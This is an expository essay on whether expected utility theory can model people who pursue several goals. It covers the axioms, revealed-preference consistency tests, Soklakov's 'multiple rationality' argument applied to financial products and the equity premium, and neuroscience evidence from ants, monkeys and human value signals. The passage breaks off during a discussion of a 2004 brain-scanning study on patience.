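# Expected utility maximisation as a model of people who pursue several goals at once

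## What expected utility theory says about a person with goals

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a person chooses between options with uncertain outcomes. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks options by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He argued that a wealthy person could sensibly buy it for 9,000 ducats but a very poor person could not, so the same prizes must be worth different amounts to each of them. The modern form dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory from a few rules about preference.

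Most people have several goals, meaning respects in which they judge outcomes better or worse. Someone looking for work, for example, may care about pay, free time and how interesting the job is. Whether expected utility theory can fit such a person with its single scale depends on what it assumes about that scale, and it assumes rather little. Readers may doubt that it can, partly because people's choices often break the theory's rules.

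### The formula

The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(option) = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, whatever the weather (utility 5). If she leaves it, she gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry with her hands free if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. She has two goals, staying dry and carrying nothing, and the utilities already combine them.

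The best choice depends on the distances between the utilities as well as their order. Suppose the three utilities were 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The order is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice.

The theory also uses the distances between utilities to represent caution about money. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares £100 for certain with a 20 per cent chance of £1,000. The gamble pays £200 on average, yet many people would take the £100. If £0 has utility 0, £100 has utility 1 and £1,000 has utility 4, the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the certain £100 is the better option. Economists call people risk averse when each extra pound adds less utility for them than the one before.

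### Three jobs

Consider a person with three job offers, each with a score out of 10 on three goals.

| | Pay | Free time | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Job B | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Job C | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Each column ranks the jobs differently: A, B, C on pay; B, C, A on free time; and C, A, B on interest. None of these scores is a utility. Expected utility theory applies only once the person has a single ranking that covers both the jobs and gambles between them, such as applying for a post that leads to A or C with equal chances. She may have reached that ranking by adding up weighted scores or in some other way.

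### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result assumes that such a ranking meets certain conditions, called axioms. The versions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

**Completeness** requires that, of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Our job seeker must be able to rank A against C, even though one pays well and the other is absorbing. Comparing two pension plans is fairly easy, but comparing curing cancer with eradicating poverty is much harder. The economist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom, since the ranking has to cover gambles that nobody will ever face. Many philosophers agree that a rational person need not have a view on every such gamble. A common weaker requirement allows gaps in a person's preferences, as long as she could fill them in without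 breaking the other axioms.

**Transitivity.** Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual defence is the money pump. Suppose the job seeker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with an offer of C. She would pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She ends up with C again, three pence poorer. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, this version fails if she can see the whole sequence in advance. She knows she would trade A for C at the last step, so accepting A at the second step would leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she stops at B. But under a different sequence of offers, even a person with perfect foresight pays a penny for something she could have kept for nothing, so a repaired version of the argument survives.

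Some philosophers still doubt that "better than" is transitive. Larry Temkin argues that when we compare three cars in pairs, a different feature may be salient each time, such as speed for one pair and safety for the next. In that case, we have no reason to expect the three verdicts to form a consistent ranking. John Broome replies that "better than" is transitive by its meaning, like "taller than".

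**Continuity** requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain. She would presumably gamble if the chance of A were 99 per cent and keep B if it were 1 per cent, so the point of indifference lies somewhere in between. The standard objection is that no odds would persuade anyone to risk death for £10. The standard reply is that people accept a small risk of death when they cross the street to pick up a £10 note. The axiom rules out giving one of several goals absolute priority. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, a buyer called Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but it violates the version of continuity that economists use for choices without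 risk.

Under the **independence** axiom, a person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Suppose a coin toss decides which job she gets. Tails gives job C in both gambles, so they differ only on heads, which gives A in one and B in the other. The expected utility formula satisfies independence because an outcome that two options share with the same probability adds the same term to both sums, and the term cancels when they are compared. Critics have attacked independence more than any other axiom, above all because of Allais's paradox, a pair of choices in which many people violate the axiom and stand by their choices.

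Expected utility theory also assumes that only the final probabilities count, however they come about. Textbooks often leave this assumption unstated, but Stefánsson lists it as a fifth axiom in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. It implies that a prize for tossing three heads in a row is worth the same as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, since each has a one in eight chance. A person who enjoys the suspense of the three tosses for its own sake does not fit this assumption.

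### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences between gambles satisfy these axioms if and only if she can be described as maximising expected utility, meaning that there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The proof also gives a way to measure utility, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already suggested in 1926. Suppose our job seeker likes A best and C least. We offer her B for certain or a gamble between A and C, and vary the odds until she has no preference between the two. Say this happens when the gamble gives a three in four chance of A. If we set the utility of C at 0 and that of A at 1, B has a utility of 3/4. If we set them at 1 and 5 instead, B has a utility of 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but B is always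 three quarters of the way from C to A.

We can't tell from her utility for B why it has that value. The free time might raise it, or the level of interest might lower it. A second job seeker who cares about quite different things could give the same answers and get the same utilities.

### Utility is a summary

The word "utility" has long misled people into thinking that the theory describes a person with only one goal. It would if "utility" meant pleasure or happiness, as it did for Jeremy Bentham and other early utilitarians. Modern economists use the word to describe a person's preferences. As the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* puts it, "Utility is an indicator of preference. It is not an object of preference." Jill takes a banana over an apple because she prefers it, perhaps for the taste or because it is easier to peel. The banana's higher utility records that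 she ranks it above the apple, but doesn't explain why she chose it.

Expected utility theory sets no limit on how many goals a person has or on what they are. She may give her money away or sacrifice her life for her child. The economist Amartya Sen suggested in 1977 that it takes several rankings to represent one person: one for narrow self-interest, one that also takes in sympathy for others, and one for commitments that can conflict with both. This departs from expected utility theory, which needs a single overall ranking at the moment of choice. To fit the theory, a person must settle every conflict between her goals, and always in a way that respects the axioms. Her utility function has to rank a monk's life as better than, worse than or equal to a happy libertine's, for example, even though there may be no good answer to which is better.

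Whether a preference fits expected utility theory also depends on how one describes the outcomes. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben over giving it to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a coin for it. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", no utilities can produce this preference, because the expected utility of the toss is an average of the two utilities and cannot exceed the higher one. This description leaves out her concern for fairness. If the outcome is instead described as "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss", her preference fits the theory.

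The repair seems right in her case, but the same method could be used to defend any preferences. If Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, we could count "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as two different outcomes, and his cycle would disappear. If we did this for everyone, the axioms would no longer exclude anything. Broome's answer is to distinguish two outcomes only where it is rational to have a preference between them. This seems to me the right kind of answer, but it requires a judgement about which concerns are reasonable, and the axioms do not supply one.

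### Describing, predicting and advising

Economists use the theory to describe, predict and advise, and it can fail at one of these jobs while doing well at another. As a description, it holds that people have beliefs about probabilities and desires of various strengths, which combine roughly as in the formula when they decide. As a predictive tool, it only has to get the choices right. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used it this way in 1948, when they tried to account for people who both gamble in casinos and insure their houses. They drew a utility curve that steepens over small sums and flattens over large ones, and it did not matter to them whether anything in the gambler's mind had that shape. As advice, the theory concerns how a person ought to choose, so evidence that people choose otherwise does not refute it.

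In 2000, Matthew Rabin identified a case in which expected utility theory describes people poorly. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, however rich or poor she was. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of winning any amount or losing $2,000. Refusing the large bet looks absurd, even though refusing the small one is ordinary caution, so the curve of her utility for money cannot fully explain her caution. An adviser could accept this and still tell her to maximise expected utility, perhaps by taking the small bet.

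The word "utility" also has to mean different things in the three uses. For prediction, a summary of preferences is enough. But Stefánsson reports a complaint from philosophers of economics that such a summary cannot explain or justify a choice. An adviser who recommends an option because it has the highest expected utility needs utilities that exist before and independently of the choice. If the person has several goals, the adviser must know how much each one matters to her, which her past choices may not show.

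### Reading preferences from choices

To test the theory, economists need to link choices to preferences. They usually do this through revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a person picks one option when she could have had another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. Treating this as a definition of preference makes completeness trivially true, because people always end up doing something. It also ignores beliefs. Romeo takes poison beside a sleeping Juliet because he thinks she is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping with her. Revealed preference is much less controversial as a method of inference, used with sensible assumptions about what people know.

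The standard test applies to purchases from budgets. One basket of goods is directly revealed preferred to another if the person bought the first when the second cost no more. These comparisons can form chains, with the first revealed preferred to the second, the second to the third, and so on. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain leads from one basket to another, the person never bought the last basket when the first was strictly cheaper.

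Two budgets are enough for a violation. This example is adapted from Echenique (2021), *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, with the numbers multiplied by ten and groceries as the goods. A shopper spends £10 each week. Apples cost £0.50 and loaves £1 in week 1, and the prices are swapped in week 2.

| | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in week 1: 4 apples, 8 loaves | £10 | £8 |
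| Bought in week 2: 10 apples | £5 | £10 |

In week 1 she bought the mixed basket when she could have bought the ten apples and had £5 left for more food, so she must prefer the mixed basket. In week 2 she bought the ten apples when she could have bought the mixed basket and had £2 left, so she must prefer the ten apples. No utility function that rises with the amount of food can represent both preferences.

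The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that always rises with more of any good fits every choice. The test does not presuppose what the shopper wants. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2010) stresses that any consistent ordering is admissible. A shopper who consistently balances taste, health and thrift can pass as easily as one who cares only about calories.

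A person can pass GARP without maximising expected utility, because GARP requires a consistent ranking but not independence. To test the full theory, experimenters replace groceries with gambles. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) had people divide a budget between three securities, each of which paid out in one of three equally likely events. They then checked the choices against three increasingly strict standards: consistency with any utility function, with one that respects stochastic dominance, and with one of the expected utility form. Respecting stochastic dominance means preferring a gamble that gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level and a higher chance of reaching some.

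### How far from consistent

Since almost everyone makes occasional mistakes, economists also measure how inconsistent a set of choices is, usually with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. A comparison counts only if the rejected basket cost no more than a set share of the budget. Economists lower this cut-off from 100 per cent until no contradictions remain, and the level it reaches is the score. In the grocery example, the rejected basket cost 50 per cent of the budget in week 1 and 80 per cent in week 2. With a cut-off of 90 per cent, both comparisons count and the contradiction remains. Just below 80 per cent, the second comparison no longer counts and the contradiction disappears, so the shopper's score is 0.8. Researchers often treat 0.95 as good enough, following a suggestion by the economist Hal Varian.

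Choi and colleagues read one minus the score as an upper bound on the share of income that a person wastes through inconsistency, here 20 per cent. Echenique objects that waste only makes sense relative to something the shopper was trying to achieve, and no utility function fits what she did. If her aim was to own the two baskets, she could have bought each in the other week for £13 in all, a saving of 35 per cent. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the score with a more careful reading. Under any well-behaved utility function, in at least one week she could have done as well for almost 20 per cent less, and under some such function she could not have saved materially more than that in any week. On this reading, the score describes her worst week rather than an average.

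The difference matters for people whose goals change from one occasion to the next. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have a Jekyll and a Hyde self with different but perfectly consistent tastes. Over ten periods, Alice's Hyde shops nine times and her Jekyll once, while Bob's two selves alternate. Both shoppers score 0.8 on the CCEI. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also describes an alternative measure, the Houtman-Maks index, which is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. On that index, Alice scores 0.9 and Bob scores 0.5.

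## The argument that apparent irrationality is several rationalities at work

Bob, the imaginary shopper with a Jekyll and a Hyde self, scores badly on measures of consistency even though neither self makes an inconsistent choice. Andrei Soklakov (2022), in *Information Geometry of Risks and Returns*, argues that real people are much like Bob. He suggests thinking of them as "multi-rational" rather than irrational, because one person has many goals and may pursue each sensibly. The argument matters to Soklakov, who has designed financial products at Deutsche Bank and Citibank, because he wants to use expected utility theory to design investments for customers whose behaviour as a whole does not fit it.

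### From the person to the product

Soklakov accepts that no single goal accounts for everything a person does, and that behavioural economists have found many departures from expected utility theory. But Soklakov disputes the usual conclusion that people are irrational, because researchers have also found reasons for many of these departures, such as the time and energy that mental shortcuts save. The paper *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* questions the same inference. An anomaly shows that an economic model has failed, and economists often take it to show that the person has failed too.

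Soklakov next argues that the reasons reflect different goals. The brain controls balance, breathing, appetite and much else at the same time. Each of these jobs has its own standard of success, and neurologists can trace many of them to separate areas of the brain. The goals may also contradict each other. Fighting and fleeing require different skills and succeed in different ways, yet everyone is capable of both to some extent. Soklakov calls this coexistence of goals in one brain "multiple rationality", and he does not assume that the goals are in harmony.

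Soklakov then turns to products, which people judge by the need they serve. An optician, for example, can work out the best lenses for clear vision without knowing what else the wearer wants from life. Similarly, expected utility theory might describe a single financial product well even if it describes the buyer badly. Soklakov warns that his equations apply to one strategy at a time and never to a whole person, who is "playing host to many strategies". These strategies can have contradictory goals and compete for the same limited resources. Some spread from person to person, and the most popular lead people to build institutions such as stock exchanges.

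The argument concludes only that the theory may work for some products, but it has a gap. A person with several goals, like the job seeker, can still fit the theory if she settles the conflicts between them consistently. Soklakov's argument therefore requires that people leave some conflicts unsettled, and the example of fighting and fleeing does not show that they do. Someone who stands up to a small dog and runs from a large one may have only one goal, to avoid being bitten.

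Having a reason for a choice is also different from maximising expected utility. A person may have a good reason to buy lottery tickets, such as fun, and still choose between tickets in a way that no utility function fits. Showing that each goal is rational in the theory's sense would require testing choices that involve only that goal.

Soklakov used to explain the same findings differently. *Why Quantitative Structuring?* (Soklakov, 2015) compares them to the results of a geometry test. Many people would make mistakes, and some mistakes would be common and predictable, as optical illusions are. The sensible response would be to build tools that help, such as the chevrons painted on motorways to help drivers judge distances, rather than to replace geometry with "behavioral geometry". On this view, departures from expected utility theory are errors that a good financial product helps people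 avoid, whereas the later view holds that many of them are not errors. Each view may be right about different choices, but they lead to different advice, and we cannot tell from the general argument which applies to a given case.

### Sen and Etzioni

Other writers had already argued that one preference ranking is not enough to describe a person. The best known is Amartya Sen, who distinguished sympathy from commitment in *Rational Fools* (1977). *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and you will feel better if the torture stops. If you feel no worse but think the torture is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, your concern is commitment. A committed person may choose something that is worse for her, whereas much of traditional economics assumed that people's choices show what is good for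 them.

The economist John Harsanyi had earlier given each person two rankings, one ethical and one personal. Sen objected that this leaves a person without guidance when the two disagree, and proposed that people also rank their rankings. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* illustrates this with a diner who prefers lamb but wishes she liked vegetarian food more. She may order the vegetarian dish because she would rather be someone who chooses it. An observer could not tell this from her order alone. Sen wrote that evidence of commitment has to come partly from other sources, such as introspection and discussion.

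Sen saw little merit in arguing over the proper definition of "rational" and thought that his criticisms held under any definition. Soklakov's proposal is partly about the word, but it also claims that expected utility theory works for the separate parts, a claim Sen did not need.

In *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1986) argued that people pursue at least two kinds of value, pleasure and morality, and that neither reduces to the other. He anticipated the worry that economists would keep adding kinds of utility until the confusion drove them back to a single one, and argued that this worry was unfounded.

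In *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, the economist Alan Isaac (1995) was not persuaded by Etzioni's case for a second utility. Etzioni held that people try to balance their moral commitments and their pleasures, and accepted that they are less likely to honour a commitment when it requires a large sacrifice. To Isaac, this looked like an ordinary trade-off. A theory that predicts behaviour must include some account of how people settle conflicts between motives. If they settle them consistently, a single utility function that includes moral outcomes can describe their choices. If they don't, adding a second utility doesn't help without an explanation of how the two produce a choice, which Etzioni had not given.

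Isaac's criticism also applies to Soklakov's later argument, because a list of a person's goals does not predict what she will do when they conflict. But in a footnote Isaac also gives what may be the clearest defence of the multi-rational idea. The philosopher John Broome had written that people who fail to reconcile morality and self-interest consistently are not acting on rational principles at all. Isaac imagines someone who has a well-considered ethical theory and knows exactly how to serve her own interests, but has no principle for choosing between the two. She rationally pursues whichever goal she takes up. Only her choice of goal lacks a principle, and Isaac doubts that any rational principle could supply the right balance.

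### Designing one product

Soklakov's equations show how expected utility theory applies to a single financial product. Here, a product is a list of what it pays in each possible outcome. Suppose a bank sells two kinds of ticket on a share index. One pays £1 if the index is higher in a year's time, and the other pays £1 if it is lower. Each costs 50p, and we ignore interest. The prices imply a 0.5 chance of a rise. An investor with £100 thinks the chance is 0.6.

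Suppose first that she wants her wealth to grow at the highest expected compound rate, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth. Her best payoff in each outcome, per pound invested, is her own probability b divided by the market's probability m:

f = b / m

This gives 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 if the index rises and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if it falls. She spends £60 on "up" tickets and £40 on "down" tickets, and ends the year with £120 or £80.

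The formula follows because, at the best split, the last penny adds the same expected utility whichever ticket she spends it on. With logarithmic utility, slightly raising the payoff in one outcome adds expected utility in proportion to b/F, where F is what she already receives there, and the cost is proportional to m. So b/(F × m) must be the same for both outcomes. Because she spends exactly her budget, that common value is 1, and F equals b/m. If she agreed with the market, she would get £100 either way and would have no reason to trade.

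Most people are more cautious than this. Economists measure their caution by relative risk aversion, R, which is 0 for someone who cares only about the average payoff and 1 for the investor above. Soklakov (2013), in *Elasticity theory of structuring*, derived a general equation for the best payoff F:

d ln F / d ln f = 1 / R

Where f is 1 per cent higher, F is 1/R per cent higher. If R is 2, the best payoff varies with the square root of f. The square roots of 1.2 and 0.8 are about 1.095 and 0.894. Those payoffs would cost 0.995, so she can scale both up slightly to use the whole budget, which gives 1.101 and 0.899.

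| Result of investing £100 | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Index rises | £120.00 | £110.10 |
| Index falls | £80.00 | £89.90 |
| Average, by her own beliefs | £104.00 | £102.02 |

The more cautious investor gives up about £2 of average profit to halve the size of her bet. The calculation does not include her other goals.

The same method yields some familiar products. Soklakov (2013), in *Deriving Derivatives*, considers an investor who expects a higher index than the market does. Near the current price, her best payoff looks like a forward contract, an agreement to buy later at a price fixed today. An investor who expects bigger swings than the market should buy something like a straddle, which pays out when the index moves far in either direction.

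The equation can also show that a product is badly designed. Using 2011 data on a European share index, Soklakov considered an investor who disagreed with the market but wanted to be careful, so she kept her view of moderate changes in the index and moved her view of extreme ones back towards the market's. Given her caution, one would expect the resulting product to imply an R above 1, but the R it implied varied widely and was negative at some index levels, where the product would suit a gambler who likes risk for its own sake.

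### The equity premium puzzle

Soklakov's main empirical test concerns the equity premium, the extra return that shares have earned over government bonds in the long run. Investors should want some reward for the greater risk of shares, but the premium has been surprisingly large. In 1985, Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott compared it with the prediction of a standard model of an economy in which near-identical people each maximise the utility of their consumption. Such people mind the risk of shares only to the extent that shares do badly when they have less to consume. The model could account for a premium of at most 0.35 per cent a year. Mehra and Prescott later put the historical figure at up to 6 per cent in compound terms.

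In Soklakov (2015), in *One Trade at a Time*, the proposed solution is to drop both the identical people and the focus on consumption. Holding shares becomes one strategy among many, which has to make sense only on its own terms. The payoff is already known, because someone who invests £1 in an index gets back whatever the index returns. One can therefore run the equations backwards and ask what an investor with a given R must believe for this to be her best product. Her beliefs then determine the premium that she expects. If the market's probabilities for the logarithm of the return follow a bell curve, the answer is:

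expected premium = (R − 1/2) × σ²

Here σ is the volatility, roughly the standard deviation of yearly returns, and σ² is the variance. An investor with R = 3 who faces a typical volatility of 20 per cent expects a premium of 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.10, or 10 per cent a year. At the same volatility, an investor with R = 1 expects 2 per cent. The formula subtracts a half because volatility reduces compound growth. For example, a 20 per cent fall followed by a 20 per cent rise leaves an investor 4 per cent down.

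Soklakov first compared this with monthly estimates of the expected premium, which Aswath Damodaran had calculated from market data from September 2008 onwards. The estimates implied values of R below 3. Mehra and Prescott had argued that any value below 10 was acceptable, and all the measurements of R they cited were also below 3.

For the comparison with realised returns, Soklakov used the S&P 500 index, including dividends, from May 2000 to April 2015. He divided the 15 years into 90 two-month periods and assumed that investors' beliefs matched the actual returns. He then took the market's probabilities from option prices and solved for the average R. He did this 42 times, starting on a different business day each time, and considered every result realistic. The realised premiums ranged from about 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, well above the 0.35 per cent limit, even though the period included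 the financial crisis. With 20 per cent volatility, these premiums correspond under the simple formula to quite ordinary R values of between 1.0 and 1.15.

This support is weaker than it may appear. The 42 runs cover almost exactly the same 15 years of one country's history, so they amount to little more than one observation. The test was also easy to pass. If any R from 0 to 3 counts as ordinary, then at 20 per cent volatility the formula allows every premium from −2 to 10 per cent. Even a premium of 0.35 per cent would have passed, with an R of about 0.59. Soklakov criticises rival theories because they allow high premiums without ruling out low ones, but his own theory has the same weakness.

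Another problem is that the calculation assumes investors' beliefs matched what happened, which makes the return they expected equal the return they got. It shows how cautious investors with correct beliefs would have been, but it can't show that real investors had them. The comparison with Damodaran's estimates avoids this assumption, although those estimates also come from market data rather than from asking investors what they expected.

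Soklakov also asks a different question from Mehra and Prescott, who wanted to know why shares are cheap enough to earn so much, given how people consume. Soklakov takes the market's prices as given and asks whether an investor of ordinary caution could reasonably buy shares at those prices. She could, which gives some support for judging a strategy separately from the rest of a person's life but doesn't explain the prices. In an appendix, Soklakov derives the prices as an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by the money each invests, but infers those beliefs from what the investors bought.

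### How much the theory rules out

Investors with different beliefs and different values of R can choose the same product. The cautious investor above, who had an R of 2 and thought the chance of a rise was 0.6, chose payoffs of 1.101 and 0.899. An investor with an R of 1 who put the chance at about 0.55 would choose the same payoffs. Soklakov proves more generally that, for any product, there are beliefs under which it would be the best purchase for an investor who wants the fastest growth. He finds this useful because it lets him translate any product into the beliefs that would justify buying it. But it also means that a single purchase can't count against the theory unless we know something about the buyer's beliefs.

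The theory excludes some behaviour only when beliefs or R are independently limited. If we know that an investor puts the chance of a rise at 0.6 and that her R is positive, she should not buy more "down" tickets than "up" tickets. In general, when R is positive, F must rise and fall with f. Soklakov requires only that R be positive, to exclude gambling. He acknowledges that the kinds of risk aversion found in nature must have subtler limits, and thinks finding them will take closer work with econometrics and neuroscience.

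Adding goals again makes the theory less restrictive. Suppose that our investor buys mostly "down" tickets. As an investment this makes no sense, but if she would lose her job in a falling market, the tickets are a sensible form of insurance. We could ask her which purpose she had, but we cannot tell from the product alone. Soklakov proves that every product that is an optimal investment is also the best solution to some hedging problem, meaning a problem of offsetting a risk. This result is useful to a bank that wants to sell its unwanted risks to investors. It is a problem for the idea that products separate a person's goals, because the same product can serve two quite different ones.

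The argument has no rule for counting goals either. Glasses help people to see, but buyers also care how they look. If a purchase does not fit one goal, we can always add another. Isaac illustrates the danger with people who tip in restaurants they will never visit again. We could credit them with a "taste for tipping", but this would explain nothing except tipping. A general wish to be fair in exchanges would explain the tip and also let us predict behaviour elsewhere. Isaac advises assuming a small number of basic motives, each with consequences for a whole class of behaviour. Without a restriction of this kind, multiple rationality can be used to excuse any choice.

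Existing products may not each answer one goal, though someone who designs products for a bank would naturally see them that way. Soklakov invites readers to pick their favourite investment product and say what optimisation problem it solves. He expects them to struggle, because nobody stated a problem when designing most of these products. Yet he also holds that products which make no rational sense do not survive. If most products on the market have no clear goal, either survival is a weak test of rationality or irrational products take a long time to disappear. His framework is more convincing as advice on designing products than as an account of why people buy existing ones.

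Soklakov says that to prove him wrong, one would need to find a pure investment strategy that systematically does worse than expected and yet survives for a long time in a competitive economy. To apply this test, researchers would have to measure investors' expectations beforehand, for example with surveys, instead of inferring them from the results. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as an investment. Lottery tickets have lost money for their buyers for centuries and still sell well, but Soklakov could reply that they are gambling or entertainment.

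Even if a strategy passed, we would not know how much of her money a person puts into it. Soklakov notes that strategies compete for limited resources within one person, but his equations take each strategy's budget as given. Two people with the same goals could divide their savings differently between a pension and a house deposit. The equations could help each of them choose a pension, but not decide how much to pay into it.

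## Whether brains and animals pursue many goals in parallel

The case for multiple rationality rests partly on the biological claim that one brain runs many processes at once, each with its own goal. Soklakov cites two animal experiments for this claim, one on ants and one on monkeys. Such experiments would help the argument only if they showed that the separate processes serve separate goals, and that the brain does not resolve conflicts between those goals by comparing them on a single scale before it acts. Many neuroscientists think the brain does make this comparison, by converting every goal into a single signal of value.

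### Lost ants

Desert ants find their nest in several ways. They keep a running total of how far and in which direction they have travelled, by counting their steps and using the sky as a compass. Biologists call this path integration. The ants also remember the views along their routes, and if neither method helps, they search in widening loops.

Wystrach, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Backtracking behaviour in lost ants*, added a fourth method to the list. They tested about 730 ants near Alice Springs, Australia, that had learned a route to a feeder, usually 8 metres from the nest. The researchers caught the ants on the way home and released them in an unfamiliar place at least 50 metres away. Ants caught 4 or 8 metres from the nest walked in the direction given by path integration. Ants caught within a metre of the nest walked the opposite way, back towards where they had come from,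 and those caught at the entrance did so for about 2 metres before they began to search. Backtracking makes sense here because an ant that has almost reached home and suddenly sees nothing familiar has probably overshot.

Ants caught 2 metres from the nest set off in no consistent direction. They did not split into two groups heading opposite ways, as they might have if each ant had picked one method. Wystrach and colleagues suggest that the directions given by the two methods may have cancelled out, or the ants may have started searching on the spot.

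Wystrach and colleagues assume that all four methods are always active and that the brain combines them, with varying weights, into one steering command. Soklakov cites their study as a finding that the ant's brain computes different strategies simultaneously, but this is an assumption of the study. Other work gives better evidence. The review *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (2024) reports that path integration runs all the time while an ant moves around near its nest. *Ants’ navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* reports that when path integration and the view point in different directions, ants of at least three species take a course in between. An ant that used one method at a time would not do this.

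Ants compute several navigational strategies in parallel, but all of the strategies have the same goal, which is to get home. *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* (Sun, Yue and Mangan, 2020) describes a model of the ant brain that gives path integration more weight when the ant is far from home, and visual memory more weight when the view is familiar. The model reproduced the trends in real ants' headings. A person with one goal and several unreliable sources of information would do well to combine them in much the same way.

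### Monkeys that learned the odds

Psychologists have often found that people reason badly about probability. Soklakov suggests that parts of the brain may reason about it well even when the person's overall behaviour hides this. He bases this on an experiment in Yang and Shadlen's *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons* (2007).

Two rhesus monkeys learned to watch four shapes appear half a second apart and then choose a red or a green target by moving their eyes. One of the targets would yield a drink. Each shape came from a set of ten and had a fixed weight, positive if it favoured red and negative if it favoured green. The four weights added up to the logarithm (base 10) of the odds that red would yield the drink. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.3, −0.5 and −0.3 add up to 0.4, so the odds on red were 10 to the power of 0.4, or about 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 72 per cent. The shapes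 could form 715 combinations, too many for the monkeys to memorise easily.

While the monkeys worked, the researchers recorded from 64 neurons in a part of the parietal cortex that helps to plan eye movements. Each neuron responds to a particular region of space, and one of the two targets always lay in that region. As the shapes appeared, the neurons' average firing rate rose and fell in proportion to the log-likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly the evidence so far favoured that target. From the second shape onwards, evidence that multiplied the odds by ten added about 2.5 spikes per second. The red and green targets swapped places at random, so the same shape could count for or against that target, which rules out the possibility that the neurons were simply responding to certain shapes. The pattern also remained after the researchers allowed for the monkey's final choice, so the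 neurons were not only signalling the coming eye movement. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* (2022) used a similar task with six shapes and concluded that the evidence is added up in the parietal cortex itself.

Soklakov describes these brain areas as "performing as expert statisticians", whereas Yang and Shadlen write more modestly of a "crude capacity for probabilistic inference". After some 130,000 practice trials each with four shapes, one monkey chose the better target about 85 per cent of the time and the other about 75 per cent. Neither had learned the weights exactly, and the neurons' firing reflected each monkey's own errors as well as the true odds. This counts against Soklakov's use of the study. If the monkeys had made mistakes because other goals overruled an accurate circuit, the circuit should have been more accurate than the monkey, but the two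 had the same biases. The experiment also gave the monkeys only one goal, the drink, so it cannot show how a brain handles several.

### A common currency

Experiments in which people trade one kind of reward for another are more relevant. Economic theories treat people as if they placed all rewards on a common scale, and Levy and Glimcher (2012) argue in *The root of all value* that a few brain areas actually do this. In a meta-analysis of earlier scanning studies, they identified one main area, part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the front of the brain.

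*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), a review that is sceptical of the idea, summarises the evidence. Activity in this region and in the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, rises with the value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. When people trade money against the chance to see attractive faces, activity in part of the region also tracks the rate at which they exchange one for the other. If signals like these determine choice, the brain settles conflicts between goals much as expected utility theory requires.

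A dispute about patience shows how hard it is to tell whether the brain has one value signal or several. In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people as they chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. Areas linked to the chemical messenger dopamine, including part of the striatum, were more active when one of the sums was available immediately. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex responded to all the choices, and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure and colleagues concluded that the brain has separate systems for immediate and delayed rewards, which would fit multiple rationality well.

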